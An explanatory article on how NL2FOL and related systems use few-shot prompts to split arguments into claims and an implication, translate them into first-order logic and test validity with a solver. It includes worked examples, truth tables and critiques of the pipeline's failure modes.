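# Using language models to split arguments into claims and implications before formal logical analysis

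## What does splitting an argument into claims and an implication involve?

Splitting an argument means sorting a passage into claims and an implication before translating it into logical symbols. The claims, or premises, are the statements that the speaker offers as reasons, and the implication, or conclusion, is the statement that the speaker draws from them. Logic students do this by hand. Researchers now also use large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to follow written instructions. A second program can then test whether the implication follows from the claims. That program works only on formulas, which don't show whether the speaker offered a statement as a premise or as the conclusion.

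"Claims" and "implication" are the terms used in NL2FOL, a system that Lalwani, Kim and colleagues (2024) built to detect logical fallacies, which are errors of reasoning that undermine an argument. Their paper, *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, first appeared in 2024 as *NL2FOL*, and the final version came out in December 2025. The system splits an argument with a few-shot prompt, an instruction that includes a handful of solved examples for the model to imitate. Further steps turn the separated statements into a formula.

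### A small example

Take this passage: "The museum closes on Mondays. Today is Monday. So the museum is closed today." The split is easy, because the word "so" marks the last sentence:

- Claim: The museum closes on Mondays.
- Claim: Today is Monday.
- Implication: The museum is closed today.

Now let M stand for "today is Monday" and C for "the museum is closed today". The opening claim becomes a conditional, an if-then formula: M ⇒ C, "if today is Monday, the museum is closed today". The other claim is just M. Joining the two with ∧ ("and") and putting the implication after a further arrow gives a formula for the whole argument:

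((M ⇒ C) ∧ M) ⇒ C

In words: if the claims are all true, so is the implication.

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every situation in which all its premises are true. A situation where all the premises are true and the conclusion is false is a counterexample, and one is enough to make the argument invalid. A conditional is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. So the formula above is false only in a counterexample, and the argument is valid exactly when the formula is true in every situation.

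Software does the same test by searching for a situation in which the formula's negation is true, rather than confirming that the formula is always true. The negation of the museum formula amounts to (M ⇒ C) ∧ M ∧ ¬C, where ¬ means "not". It is true only if both claims hold and the museum is open. With two letters, there are only four situations to try.

| M | C | M ⇒ C | (M ⇒ C) ∧ M | ((M ⇒ C) ∧ M) ⇒ C | Negation |
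|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | true | false | true | false |

The negation is true only if M is true and C is false, which happens only in the second row. But M ⇒ C, one of the claims, is false in that row. The last column is therefore false in every row, so no counterexample exists and the argument is valid.

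If the split misses the claim about Mondays, what remains is "Today is Monday, so the museum is closed today", or M ⇒ C. Its negation, M ∧ ¬C, is true in the second row, which gives a counterexample where it is Monday and the museum is open. If the split misses "today is Monday" instead, the formula becomes (M ⇒ C) ⇒ C. The counterexample is then in the bottom row, where it is some other day, the museum is open, and the rule about Mondays still holds. In both cases, the mistake in the split alone turns a valid argument into an invalid one.

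(People do say "It's Monday, so the museum is closed" and expect listeners to fill in the rest. That is a separate difficulty, the unstated premise.)

Validity does not depend on whether the claims are true. If the museum really closes on Tuesdays, the argument is still valid, though it no longer gives anyone a reason to stay at home. Logicians call an argument sound when it is valid and its premises are true. P. D. Magnus, Tim Button and their co-authors also point out in *The scope of logic*, a chapter of the Open Logic Project's textbook *forall x*, that many good arguments are invalid. Their example is that it has snowed in Calgary every winter so far, so it will snow there this winter. The premise makes the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. A test for validity alone rejects that argument along with the bad ones, which matters a good deal for anyone who wants to test newspaper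 columns this way.

### From a truth table to a solver

Single letters are enough to check the museum argument, but they lose part of its meaning. "The museum closes on Mondays" is about every Monday, while M ⇒ C is only about today. First-order logic is a formal language that can express this difference. It has names for objects, predicates for their properties and relations, the connectives already used, and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). The claims become ∀d (Monday(d) ⇒ Closed(d)) and Monday(today), and the implication becomes Closed(today). The argument is still valid, but we can no longer check it with a four-row table, because a situation may now contain any number of days.

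A solver is a program that searches for a situation that makes a given formula true, or shows that there is none. To test an argument, one gives the solver the negation of the argument's formula. If the solver finds a situation that makes the negation true, that situation is a counterexample. If it shows that there is none, the argument is valid. A SAT solver works on formulas built from letters and connectives, while an SMT solver also handles formulas about numbers, lists, strings and other kinds of data (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023, *Logic-LM*). Course slides from UMass Amherst give an example that no truth table could settle. The formula y > 15 ⇒ y > 10 is valid, because its negation would need a number above 15 that is not above 10. The reverse, y > 10 ⇒ y > 15, is not valid, and a solver could return y = 12 as a counterexample.

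A solver, however, checks only the form of an argument, not what its symbols mean. Suppose the passage ends "So the museum is shut today", and a careless translation uses a new letter S for "shut". The solver then finds a counterexample in which it is Monday and the museum is closed but not shut. Magnus et al. make the same point about the step from "Priya is an ophthalmologist" to "Priya is an eye doctor", which is safe because of what the words mean but has no valid form. Natural language inference (NLI) covers steps like these. It is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. An NLI program can infer "shut" from "closed" because it relies on ordinary meaning, but for the same reason its results lack the guarantee that a solver gives.

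### Two confusing words

"Claim" also has a nearly opposite use. In argument mining, the branch of language processing that extracts arguments from text automatically, researchers often use "claim" for the statement being argued for and distinguish it from the premises or evidence. Some textbooks do the same, including a logic textbook from Wisconsin Pressbooks that describes the conclusion as "the claim that's being backed up". On that usage, the museum passage's only claim is "The museum is closed today", the one statement that NL2FOL does not count as a claim. Anyone comparing results across the two literatures has to swap the labels first. Models may well confuse the two senses too, since they learn from text that contains both, and solved examples in a few-shot prompt are one way to show which sense is meant.

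"Implication" is more confusing, because many logicians use it for the if-then connective. The museum formula contains two of these connectives, written as arrows. One is part of a claim (if it is Monday, the museum is closed), and the other joins the claims to what follows from them, C. NL2FOL uses "implication" only for C, not for either arrow.

The Open Logic Project's *Semantic concepts*, another chapter of *forall x*, shows that A entails C exactly when the conditional from A to C is a tautology, that is, true in every situation. This allows a solver to test an argument by testing one formula. But a conditional can be true in some situations without being a tautology. On a Tuesday, "if today is Monday, the museum is closed today" is true because today is not Monday, but that doesn't show that its being Monday entails that the museum is closed. For this reason, the chapter avoids the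 word "implies" as far as possible.

### Where the step comes from

Logic teaching is the oldest source of guidance on splitting arguments. The Open Logic Project's *Arguments*, the opening chapter of *forall x*, teaches students to start by separating the conclusion from the premises. They learn to look for indicator words, such as "so", "therefore" and "hence", which tend to come before a conclusion, and "since" and "because", which tend to come before a premise. The conclusion can also come first, as in "The museum is closed today. After all, it closes on Mondays, and today is Monday." Indicator words are not fully reliable, and the chapter advises that "there is no substitute for a good nose". For example, "The museum has been closed since Monday" contains "since" but no argument.

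In teaching critical thinking, splitting an argument is part of a larger task. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, describe the usual training of human learners as three stages: identify an argument, reconstruct it, and evaluate it. Reconstruction means listing every premise, stated or not, and arranging them so that the conclusion follows. Splitting covers only the part of reconstruction that the text supplies, but it often involves some rewriting. Suppose a friend says, "Don't bother with the bus. The museum closes on Mondays, and what day is it? Monday. So it's closed." Splitting this argument requires removing the command, which is neither true nor false, rewriting the question and its answer as "Today is Monday", and replacing "it" in the last sentence with "the museum".

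Argument mining set out to automate this work for debates, legal documents, reviews and news. It typically produces a map of which statements a writer offers in support of which others. The map doesn't show whether that support holds up, and checking this takes something like a solver.

In 2023, several groups had language models translate logic problems into formulas and left the reasoning to other software. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) gave the model eight solved examples, had it translate the premises and conclusion into first-order logic, and passed the result to Prover9, an automated theorem prover. With GPT-4, LINC reached 98.3 percent accuracy on ProofWriter, a set of synthetic problems with many short premises, which was 26 percentage points better than asking GPT-4 to reason step by step in words. On FOLIO, where experts wrote the problems in more natural English, LINC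 scored 72.5 percent and step-by-step reasoning scored 75.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Logic-LM has a similar design, with a choice of solvers and a loop that sends error messages back to the model for correction.

None of these systems had to split an argument. Each item in *FOLIO* (2022) lists premises and conclusions separately, and the task is to say whether each conclusion is true, false or unknown. Logic-LM takes a problem and a separately stated goal as input. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) describes LINC, Logic-LM and a third system, SatLM, as a pipeline of two stages, translation and then solving. Two stages are enough only because the people who wrote the test problems had already done the splitting.

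Running prose has no such labels. Ryu and colleagues collected 297 arguments, averaging 398 words each, from the *New York Times* column "Room for Debate". The conclusion of an argument like these may come at the top or in the middle, mixed in with grounds, asides, repetitions and rhetorical questions. An argument may also contain a chain of inferences, such as "Today is Monday, so the museum is closed, so the guided tour isn't running." The middle statement is the conclusion of one inference and a premise of the next, but a split with a single implication can give it only one of these roles. If it is listed with the claims, the solver treats it as given and never tests the step that led to it.

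### Why split before translating

*NL2FOL* argues against asking a model to turn a whole passage into a formula in a single step, partly because doing so is difficult. The model would have to find the conclusion, resolve the pronouns, choose the predicates and place the quantifiers all at once. It could go wrong in many ways, and each of those tasks is easier alone. Later results fit this, at least for translation. When Ryu and colleagues had a human expert check 209 translations by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, 99.0 percent were correct. The model was translating premises and conclusions that an earlier stage had written out as separate statements, so the result is little evidence of how well it would handle a raw newspaper column. It also suggests that, for recent models, most of the remaining difficulty is in the steps before translation.

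Splitting also produces a version of the argument that people can check. Almost anyone can read two claims and an implication in plain English and judge whether the writer of an editorial meant them, but few readers can do this with a long first-order formula.

The remaining reason is that errors can be traced to a stage. Olausson and colleagues could do this for translation because they could inspect LINC's formulas. In one failure, the premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. Prover9 could not conclude that Harry gains knowledge because the formulas left out the fact that Harry is a person. In another, the model translated "Nazi German politician" as a single predicate, so the prover could not derive that the man was German. Some failures were syntax errors, which occurred in 13 percent of GPT-4's formulas and 38 percent of those from StarCoder+,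 a much smaller model.

A written split lets a reader apply this kind of diagnosis one stage earlier. If a solver finds the museum argument invalid, the reader can check whether the claim about Mondays is missing from the list, and then whether the translation used one symbol for "closed" throughout. The argument itself is at fault only if both are in order. But if the split drops a claim and no later step restores it, the solver will give a correct answer about the wrong argument.

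## How does a few-shot prompt extract the claims and the implication?

NL2FOL splits a passage in a single call to a language model. Apart from its examples, the prompt is only a few lines long, and Lalwani and colleagues print it in an appendix. It opens with a rule about how many claims and implications there can be, gives the solved examples, adds two rules about wording, and ends with the passage to split. The model answers with a claim and an implication. Most later stages receive only those two pieces of text, so anything the model leaves out of them is hard to recover.

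### The prompt, rule by rule

In the one example the appendix shows, someone says "I met a tall man who loved to eat cheese" and now believes that all tall people like it too. The solution gives "A tall man loves cheese" as the claim and "All tall people like cheese" as the implication. No rule covers some of the changes, which are dropping the meeting, putting the past tense into the present, and removing "I believe". Removing "I believe" matters most because it changes the conclusion from one about the speaker's state of mind to one about tall people in general. Meeting one tall man may well have led the speaker to this belief, but it is too little evidence that all tall people like cheese.

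NL2FOL's *Translation Pipeline*, a documentation page for the released code, has two more examples. In one, a student complains about two dull courses at a university called UF and adds, "I don't think it's a good university." The implication becomes "UF is not a good university", with "it" replaced and "not" moved to where a translation into logic needs it. The other example is two rhetorical questions: what can our new maths teacher know, and have you seen how fat she is? The split has to turn both questions into statements and swap their order, because the conclusion comes first. The claim is that the teacher is fat, and the implication is that she doesn't know anything. A few examples can show all these changes, while written instructions for them would be long and probably incomplete.

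The examples also set the layout of the answer, which matters because the program reads the answer line by line, looks for the words "Claim" and "Implication", and stores whatever follows the colon. If the model wrote "Premise" instead of "Claim", the program would find no claim.

The rule *"There can be multiple claims but only one implication"* suits the final formula, which has all the claims on one side of an arrow and the implication on the other. The program stores the claims together as one string. In an example from the NL2FOL usage guide, that string holds both "All birds can fly" and "Penguins are birds". This works if the model puts all the claims on one line. If it starts a new line labelled "Claim" for each claim, every line overwrites the one before, and only the last claim is kept. With the museum passage, the program could keep "Today is Monday" and lose the rule about closing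 on Mondays. It would then send an incomplete argument to the solver, even though the model had split the passage correctly.

The prompt includes the rule "Do not use any subordinating conjunctions in the implication." Subordinating conjunctions are words such as "because", "since", "although" and "if", which attach one clause to another. The rule is probably meant to keep reasons out of the conclusion. Given "So the museum is closed, because it's Monday", a model might copy the whole sentence as the implication. This would put "It's Monday" on the wrong side of the arrow, as something to prove instead of something given. But some conclusions are conditional, such as "So if you come on a Monday, you won't get in." A model that follows the rule may shorten this to "You won't get in", which is a stronger statement than the speaker made. Keeping the "if" would not help much, since a later clean-up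 step in NL2FOL replaces any arrow inside the claim or the implication with "and".

The prompt includes the instruction "Replace pronouns with the appropriate nouns so that there are no pronouns." This is needed because the next prompt handles the claim and the implication separately, so an "it" in the implication would have nothing to refer to. Repeating the noun also helps the program match the two parts, since the NL2FOL code compares their noun phrases and gives identical ones the same variable without calling the model again. However, the model may choose the wrong noun. In "The trustees sacked the guards because they were asleep", it has to decide who was asleep, and if it writes "the trustees", the mistake can't be detected from the claim alone.

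The prompt has no rule for a passage that has only one part. The first version of *NL2FOL* allows for sentences with no claim, but its prompt mentions only "multiple claims". When the input was "Everyone is doing the Low-Carb Diet", the system produced a formula meaning that if someone is doing something, then someone is doing something. That is true in every situation, so the system classified a fallacy as valid. Lalwani and colleagues describe the input as an implication without a claim. It seems at least as natural to read it as a claim about popularity whose conclusion (you should try the diet too) the speaker leaves to the listener. On either reading, the system should have left one of the two slots empty.

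### Tuning on twenty examples

To tune the prompts, Lalwani and colleagues took 20 arguments from LOGIC, a collection of 2,449 common fallacies that come mostly from quiz websites. They worked out the correct output of each stage by hand and split the arguments into ten training and ten validation examples. For each prompt, they began with a simple description of the task and added four to six randomly chosen training examples. They tried the prompt on the validation examples and revised it to address common mistakes. After five rounds, they kept the version that had done best on the validation examples.

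Ten validation examples are enough to expose a frequent mistake, but they may miss a rarer one. If a prompt fails on three inputs in ten, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. If it fails on one input in twenty, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Conditional conclusions could easily be as rare as one in twenty in a collection of quiz questions. A perfect score would not be very reassuring, because even a prompt that fails on a quarter of all inputs would get one about 6 percent of the time.

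The real situation is somewhat worse than these figures suggest, because the same ten examples were used both to revise the prompts and to choose the winner. The winning score is therefore likely to be too high, and a single argument can decide between two versions. The figures also depend on the examples being typical of the arguments the system will be given later. All 20 are fallacies, so they can't show how the prompts do on good arguments. Lalwani and colleagues limit their results to "short and structured premises" and leave texts of several paragraphs as an open question.

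So small a set takes little effort to make, and nobody has to train a model. Someone who wants to split legal opinions or letters to the editor could annotate 20 of them and repeat the procedure. It may also be worth repeating for each new model. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, failed to complete the NL2FOL pipeline in most cases. Lalwani and colleagues suspect that it was poor at following instructions, which matters because the program has to find specific labels in the model's output.

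### What the format leaves out

Even a perfect prompt could not get some arguments into the form of several claims and one implication. Consider this passage:

"The river rose two metres last night, so the footbridge is under water. When the footbridge is under water, nobody can reach the island. So nobody can reach the island today."

"The footbridge is under water" is an intermediate conclusion, like "the museum is closed" in the earlier argument about the guided tour. Let R stand for the river rising, W for the footbridge being under water, and N for nobody being able to reach the island. The table shows how a solver's result for the passage depends on where W is placed.

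| Where W goes | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Among the claims | (R ∧ W ∧ (W ⇒ N)) ⇒ N | Valid |
| Nowhere | (R ∧ (W ⇒ N)) ⇒ N | Counterexample: R true, W and N false |
| Implication of its own split | R ⇒ W | Counterexample: R true, W false |
| Claim in a further split | (W ∧ (W ⇒ N)) ⇒ N | Valid |

If W is among the claims, the solver finds the argument valid, but R isn't needed. The argument would still be valid if the speaker had said that the river *fell* two metres. If the split leaves W out, the solver finds a counterexample in which the river rose, the footbridge stayed dry and people walked across. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't show which of the speaker's two steps is weak. The last two rows show that the step from the footbridge to the island is fine, while the step from the river to the footbridge needs something more, such as how high the footbridge stands. Getting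 those two rows takes two splits, and the prompt allows only one.

Independent reasons are another problem. Suppose the speaker adds, "Besides, the warden has closed the island for the nesting season." This reason has nothing to do with the river, but it goes in the same list as the other claims, and the formula joins them all with "and". An extra premise can't make a valid argument invalid, but joining the claims this way causes a problem when someone checks whether they are true. If the river never rose, the combined claim is false, even though the warden's order may be reason enough to stay at home.

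Objections fit even less well. A speaker might say, "You may think that the footbridge is dry, but I've just seen it under water." If the model lists both the objection and the reply as claims, they contradict each other. A counterexample would have to make all the claims true, which is impossible, so the solver will find the argument valid whatever its conclusion is. Dropping the objection is better, but then the list no longer shows what the reply is answering.

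A passage can also have two final conclusions, for instance that nobody can reach the island and that today's wedding there can't go ahead. The model can join them with "and", but then one invalid inference makes the whole argument invalid, even if the other inference is valid. Or it can keep one conclusion and drop the other.

### Building a graph

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, avoid most of these problems by having the model build a graph. Each statement in the argument is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the source supports or attacks the target. The arrows may not form a loop. The system builds the graph over a series of prompts, and these are the main ones:

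1. List the components of the argument, leaving out whatever plays no part in it.
2. Rewrite each component so that it makes sense alone, without pronouns or missing words.
3. Pick out the main conclusion from the list.
4. Find the components that support or attack that conclusion, then the components that support or attack *those*, and so on.

The recursive search in step 4 is the main part of the method. In each query, the model receives the full text, the list of components and one target, and returns the numbers of the components that bear on the target, or 0 if there are none. The returned components join a queue and become targets themselves, each at most once. For the river passage, a correct run would start with the statement about the island as the target and return the statements about the footbridge and about what happens when it floods. The query about the footbridge would then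 return the statement about the river. This would place the footbridge statement between the other two as an intermediate conclusion, although no prompt mentions intermediate conclusions.

Other, optional stages refine the result. One tries to place any component that the search failed to reach. Another separates linked premises, which support a conclusion jointly, from convergent premises, which support it independently. (In the caption to their main example, Pirozelli and colleagues use "convergent" for premises that work together, the opposite of their definition.) Another stage handles objections, which can be rebuttals that attack a statement or undercuts that attack the step from one statement to another. Their example is the argument that it rained because the lawn is wet. "The lawn isn't wet at all" is a rebuttal, and "The sprinkler ran overnight" is an undercut, since it accepts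 that the lawn is wet but offers another explanation.

Some of the refinements carry risks for logical analysis. An optional stage near the start merges closely connected components, such as a conditional and what follows from it. In the river passage, this could merge "When the footbridge is under water, nobody can reach the island" with the conclusion about today, which would remove the inference between them. Pirozelli and colleagues report that the system sometimes merged a premise with the conclusion.

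Then there is the ban on loops. If two leftover components each support the other, the system merges them into one. The aim is to stop a statement from supporting itself, but a speaker who argues in a circle does exactly that, and the merged node hides it. (NL2FOL is no better placed here. A circular argument comes out as something like P ⇒ P, which is valid.)

### The teacher who must approve all students

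Pirozelli and colleagues illustrate the system with an argument from Marcus Sacrini's textbook on argumentation. It is about a college where a teacher has to approve all students, meaning that nobody may fail. Slightly shortened, the components that the system lists are:

1. The teacher must approve all students.
2. Students who fail would drop out.
3. The college board doesn't want to lose their tuition fees.
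4. If academic merit came first, the situation would be different.
5. Academic merit does not come first at this college.
6. The director told a departmental meeting that financial balance is the absolute priority this semester.

Besides replacing pronouns, the rewriting changed the meaning of two components. In the input, a slip has failure leading to students "failing to drop out", the reverse of what the argument needs. In the rewritten component, they drop out, a correction almost any reader would make. The change to component 4 is less helpful. In the input, things "could be different" if merit came first, but the rewritten version replaces "could" with "would", which turns a possibility into a certainty. Neither change is marked in the list.

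Component 1 is the main conclusion, so the system first looks for whatever supports or attacks it. A human reader can roughly predict the structure from the passage's connecting words. "Since" introduces 2 and 3 as grounds for 1, and they support it jointly, because drop-outs would not trouble the board if it didn't care about the fees. "As" introduces the director's announcement as a ground for 5. That makes 5 an intermediate conclusion, and the system can find its support when 5 becomes a target.

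Components 4 and 5 show why the role of a statement matters. In a plain list of claims, they would look like grounds for the conclusion: if merit came first, the teacher would not have to approve everyone; merit doesn't come first; so the teacher has to. This inference, called denying the antecedent, is a fallacy because the teacher might be free to fail students for some other reason. In the passage, though, 4 describes a circumstance that would defeat the conclusion, and 5 states that it doesn't hold. This is a reasonable way to argue, and a graph with attacking arrows can represent it.

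After the explicit components, the system adds two implicit premises. One is that the board will act to stop students from failing, given its interest in the fees, and the other is that the teacher has to follow the board's wishes.

An objection may not get its own node in the graph. In another example from Pirozelli and colleagues, the speaker argues that thieves must have escaped down a short corridor because a guard in the long one saw nothing. The speaker admits that the guard might have been asleep but thinks it highly unlikely. The system puts this objection and the reply to it into a single component, probably because they share a sentence, so no arrow can connect them.

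### Calls, structure and errors

NL2FOL needs one call to split a passage of any length. The graph system needs one call for each component it expands, plus at least one to list the components and one to find the conclusion. That makes six calls for the river passage and eight for the six explicit components about the teacher, before any optional stage. The difference matters less if the split is only the start of a longer process. The documentation's estimates for the full NL2FOL pipeline range from 30–60 seconds to several minutes per argument, because the later stages make many more calls.

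The extra calls give the user the intermediate conclusions, the grouping of premises and the objections, but they also create more opportunities for errors. The search can choose only from the list of components, so a statement that the model misses at the start can't appear later as a premise. If the model picks the wrong main conclusion, the search starts in the wrong place. The conclusion also has to be on the list, so the system can't handle an argument whose conclusion the speaker leaves unstated, which is the same problem NL2FOL had with the low-carb diet example.

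Pirozelli and colleagues also found that the graphs varied considerably from one run to the next, and they suggest generating several and choosing the most coherent. A coherent graph may still be wrong. The NL2FOL code turns off random sampling for Llama models, so they should split an argument the same way each time, even if the split is wrong.

NL2FOL makes fewer kinds of mistakes when it splits an argument, but they are harder to repair because it has no stage that compares the claims with the original passage. The graph system at least goes back to components it left unattached. Lalwani and colleagues report that reviewers examined 100 of NL2FOL's wrong predictions and traced 19 to the split.

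The two designs could also work together. Any conclusion in a graph, with its supporting premises, is the kind of split that NL2FOL uses. Linked premises would go into one split as joint claims, and each convergent premise would get its own split. The river passage would give the solver two formulas to test, the same two that located the weak step in the table. This scheme has no equivalent for the attacking arrows, so someone would still have to judge separately whether the speaker had answered the objections.

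## How do the extracted parts become a formula that a solver can test?

After the split, NL2FOL has the claims and the implication as separate pieces of English. To turn them into a formula, it has to identify the objects in the argument, what is said about them, and whether each statement covers every object of a kind or only some. It makes most of these decisions with further few-shot prompts. Ordinary code then combines the answers into a formula, a compiler rewrites the formula for a solver, and the solver looks for a counterexample.

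### Objects and properties

Lalwani and colleagues' main example has the claim "A tall man loves cheese" and the implication "All tall people like cheese". They prompt the model to identify the *referring expressions* in each half, meaning the noun phrases, pronouns and names that refer to objects. The claim refers to the man and the cheese, and the implication to the people and the cheese.

The program then pairs each expression in the claim with each one in the implication. Identical expressions count as the same object. For any other pair, the model picks one of four labels: the two are equal, the claim's object is a subset of the implication's, the implication's object is a subset of the claim's, or they are unrelated. Equal expressions share a variable, so the cheese is c in both halves. The man becomes x and the people become y, and the model labels x a subset of y. (A single man isn't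 strictly a subset of anything, but the label only has to record that he is one of the people.)

Another prompt extracts properties, which become predicates. The claim gives Tall(x) and Love(x, c), and the implication gives Tall(y) and Like(y, c). Love and Like are unrelated symbols to a solver, so NL2FOL runs an NLI check on pairs of properties. Wherever one entails the other, it adds a conditional to the formula as background knowledge.

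A predicate must also take the same number of objects every time, or the solver will reject the file. When the model is inconsistent about this, the NL2FOL code cuts the longer versions down to match the shortest. This does little harm in "Ann eats fish, so Ann eats", but it can change what an argument means. In "Ann lied, so Ann lied to Bob", the claim contains Lied(a) and the implication contains Lied(a, b). The code deletes Bob, which leaves Lied(a) on both sides, so the solver finds a bad argument valid.

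Finally, the model combines the properties of each half, the claims and the implication, into a logical form, and the program assembles the formula (claims ∧ background) ⇒ implication.

### The tall man by hand

With the claim put first, the formula that Lalwani and colleagues give for the tall man is:

((∃x (Tall(x) ∧ Love(x, c))) ∧ (∀x (Love(x, c) ⇒ Like(x, c))) ∧ (∀x (Like(x, c) ⇒ Love(x, c)))) ⇒ (∀y (Tall(y) ⇒ Like(y, c)))

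The formula opens with the claim that some tall person loves cheese. Two conditionals follow, stating the background knowledge that whoever loves cheese likes it and whoever likes cheese loves it. The implication, that every tall person likes cheese, comes after the main arrow. Each quantifier binds its own x, so x need not be the same person in each part. The subset label affected the choice of quantifiers but doesn't appear in the formula.

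In a counterexample the implication is false, so some tall person doesn't like cheese. The claim is true, so some tall person loves it, and by the background knowledge that person also likes it. So these must be two different people. Call them John and Jane:

| Person | Tall | Loves cheese | Likes cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | true | true | true |
| Jane | true | false | false |

Now check the parts in turn.

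- Like ⇒ Love holds for John, since both sides are true, and for Jane, since both are false.
- Love ⇒ Like holds for the same reasons.
- Someone is tall and loves cheese, namely John.
- "Every tall person likes cheese" holds for John but fails for Jane.

Everything before the main arrow is true and the implication is false, so the argument is invalid. It fails even though the background knowledge assumes more than the argument needs. The argument needs only the step from loving to liking, but the background knowledge also includes the step from liking to loving. That second step is false, since many people like cheese without loving it.

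### The compiler and the solver

Solvers read formulas in a standard language called SMT-LIB, which puts each connective in front of the things it connects. NL2FOL's compiler breaks the formula into symbols, moves the connectives to the front, declares every predicate and variable, and negates the whole formula. Slightly tidied, the central part of the file for the tall man looks like this:

```
(assert (not (=>
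  (and (exists ((x BoundSet)) (and (Tall x) (Love x c)))
       (forall ((x BoundSet)) (=> (Love x c) (Like x c)))
       (forall ((x BoundSet)) (=> (Like x c) (Love x c))))
  (forall ((y BoundSet)) (=> (Tall y) (Like y c))))))
```

Because of the "not" near the start, the solver has to find a situation in which the claims and background hold but "every tall person likes cheese" is false. That last condition is equivalent to ∃y (Tall(y) ∧ ¬Like(y, c)), which is true because Jane is tall and doesn't like cheese.

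"BoundSet" is a *sort*, a kind of object. According to NL2FOL's *SMT Solving*, variables with a quantifier go into one sort and those without go into another. Here the people are in one and the cheese is in the other, so the quantifiers range only over people and the solver never has to check whether the cheese is tall. But if a variable without a quantifier fills the same slot of a predicate as one with a quantifier, the compiler's published algorithm puts both in the same sort.

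Some arguments fail at this point. Suppose someone says, "Ann believes that the earth is flat, so there is something that Ann believes." A natural translation is Believes(ann, Flat(earth)) ⇒ ∃x Believes(ann, x). The second slot of Believes holds a statement to the left of the arrow and an object to the right. These sorts are incompatible, so the compiler reports an error, even though the argument looks good.

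If the file compiles, it goes to the CVC4 solver. "Satisfiable" means the solver found a counterexample, and NL2FOL classifies the argument as a fallacy. "Unsatisfiable" means the argument is valid. The solver can also return "unknown", because no program can settle every first-order formula. In that case, the documentation suggests trying another solver or a simpler formula. The compiler also has an option to limit the search to situations with finitely many objects.

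The solver's output is hard to read, so a language model puts the counterexample into words. Its prompt contains the claim, the implication, the referring expressions, the properties, the formula and the solver's result. The solver's guarantee doesn't cover this explanation. In the example Lalwani and colleagues print, John likes cheese, Jane is tall, and there is "no constraint" on whether Jane likes cheese. But the counterexample works only if Jane doesn't like cheese, because otherwise every tall person in the situation would like it and the implication would be true.

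### The boy on the skateboard

Lalwani and colleagues also work through an argument that passes the test. A boy is jumping on a skateboard in the middle of a red bridge, and the conclusion is that he does a skateboarding trick. With b for the boy, s for the skateboard and y for the trick, and again with the claims put first, the formula is:

(JumpsOn(b, s) ∧ inMiddleOf(b, bridge) ∧ Red(bridge) ∧ ∀x (JumpsOn(x, s) ⇒ Does(x, y))) ⇒ Does(b, y)

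In a counterexample, everything before the main arrow would be true and Does(b, y) would be false. The rule that begins with ∀ covers everyone, including the boy, so we can put b in place of x to get JumpsOn(b, s) ⇒ Does(b, y). Since JumpsOn(b, s) is true, Does(b, y) must also be true. This contradicts the assumption that Does(b, y) is false, so the negation is unsatisfiable and the argument is valid.

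The unstated rule about jumping affects the result, while the colour of the bridge and the boy's position on it do not. Without the rule, the solver could find a case where the boy jumps on the skateboard without doing a trick, and the argument would count as a fallacy. The rule is also broader than the check that produced it. The NLI model failed to connect JumpsOn(x, s) with Does(x, y) and detected the link only after the program had put "boy" and "skateboard" back in. The formula then applies the result to anyone who jumps on the skateboard, including people who fall off immediately. This doesn't matter here, because the argument is only about the boy.

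The formula treats b as the name of a particular boy instead of using a quantifier. This is reasonable because "the boy" in the implication is the same boy as in the claim. If each half had its own ∃, the implication would mean only that somebody does a trick.

### Where the quantifiers come from

The program chooses quantifiers based on the subset labels, although the ∀ on the implication in the tall man's formula also matches the word "all" in the sentence. If an object in the claim is a subset of one in the implication, the program puts ∃ on the claim and ∀ on the implication. This assumes that an argument from a member of a group to the group itself is a generalization. The assumption is often right for fallacies, since generalizing from too few cases is a common fallacy.

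The NL2FOL documentation also describes a strategy that puts ∃ on every object in both halves and keeps ∀ only for the background rules. The program writes both versions of the formula. According to the documentation, the solver typically receives the ∃ version because it gives better results.

The choice can reverse the result. Suppose the speaker who met the tall man concludes either that all tall people like cheese or that some do. Suppose also that the model labels the man a subset of the people in both cases, and that the background knowledge includes Love ⇒ Like.

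| Conclusion | Quantifiers from subset labels | ∃ on every object |
|---|---|---|
| All tall people like cheese | Fallacy (right) | Valid (wrong) |
| Some tall people like cheese | Fallacy (wrong) | Valid (right) |

Neither strategy takes the words "all" and "some" into account, so each gives the same result in both rows. With ∃ everywhere, "all tall people like cheese" becomes "some tall person likes cheese", and the tall man is enough to make that true. So if the code works as the documentation describes, the usual version of the formula would fail to detect the fallacy that Lalwani and colleagues use to explain the system.

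Their six sample outputs fit the documentation fairly well. Four have ∃ in both halves, two have no quantifiers, and none has ∀ on the implication. One of the four is the formula for the low-carb diet, in which "everyone" became "someone". In another, about two dogs fighting in a field, the conclusion that the dogs are outside becomes "something is outside".

The version with ∃ everywhere can still catch many fallacies, because a bad conclusion often introduces a new predicate. One sample argues that Y is better than X because Y is new and X has been around for years. No premise links being new to being better, so the solver easily finds a counterexample whatever the quantifiers are. This version is most likely to miss fallacies that keep the same predicates and change only the quantity.

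The clean-up step creates another problem by turning arrows inside each half into "and", which works for ∃ but not for ∀. The formula ∃x (Tall(x) ⇒ Like(x, c)) is true if anyone isn't tall, so "some tall person likes cheese" needs "and". But "all tall people like cheese" needs the arrow. With "and", it becomes ∀y (Tall(y) ∧ Like(y, c)), which means that everyone is tall and likes cheese, and is false if even one person isn't tall. The same problem affects a solved example in NL2FOL's prompt, which translates "Smacking children stops bad behavior" as a conditional from being smacked to not behaving badly. After the clean-up, with ∃ in front, the formula means that some child was smacked and doesn't behave badly. The tall man's published formula keeps its arrow, so the code quoted in the documentation can't have produced it.

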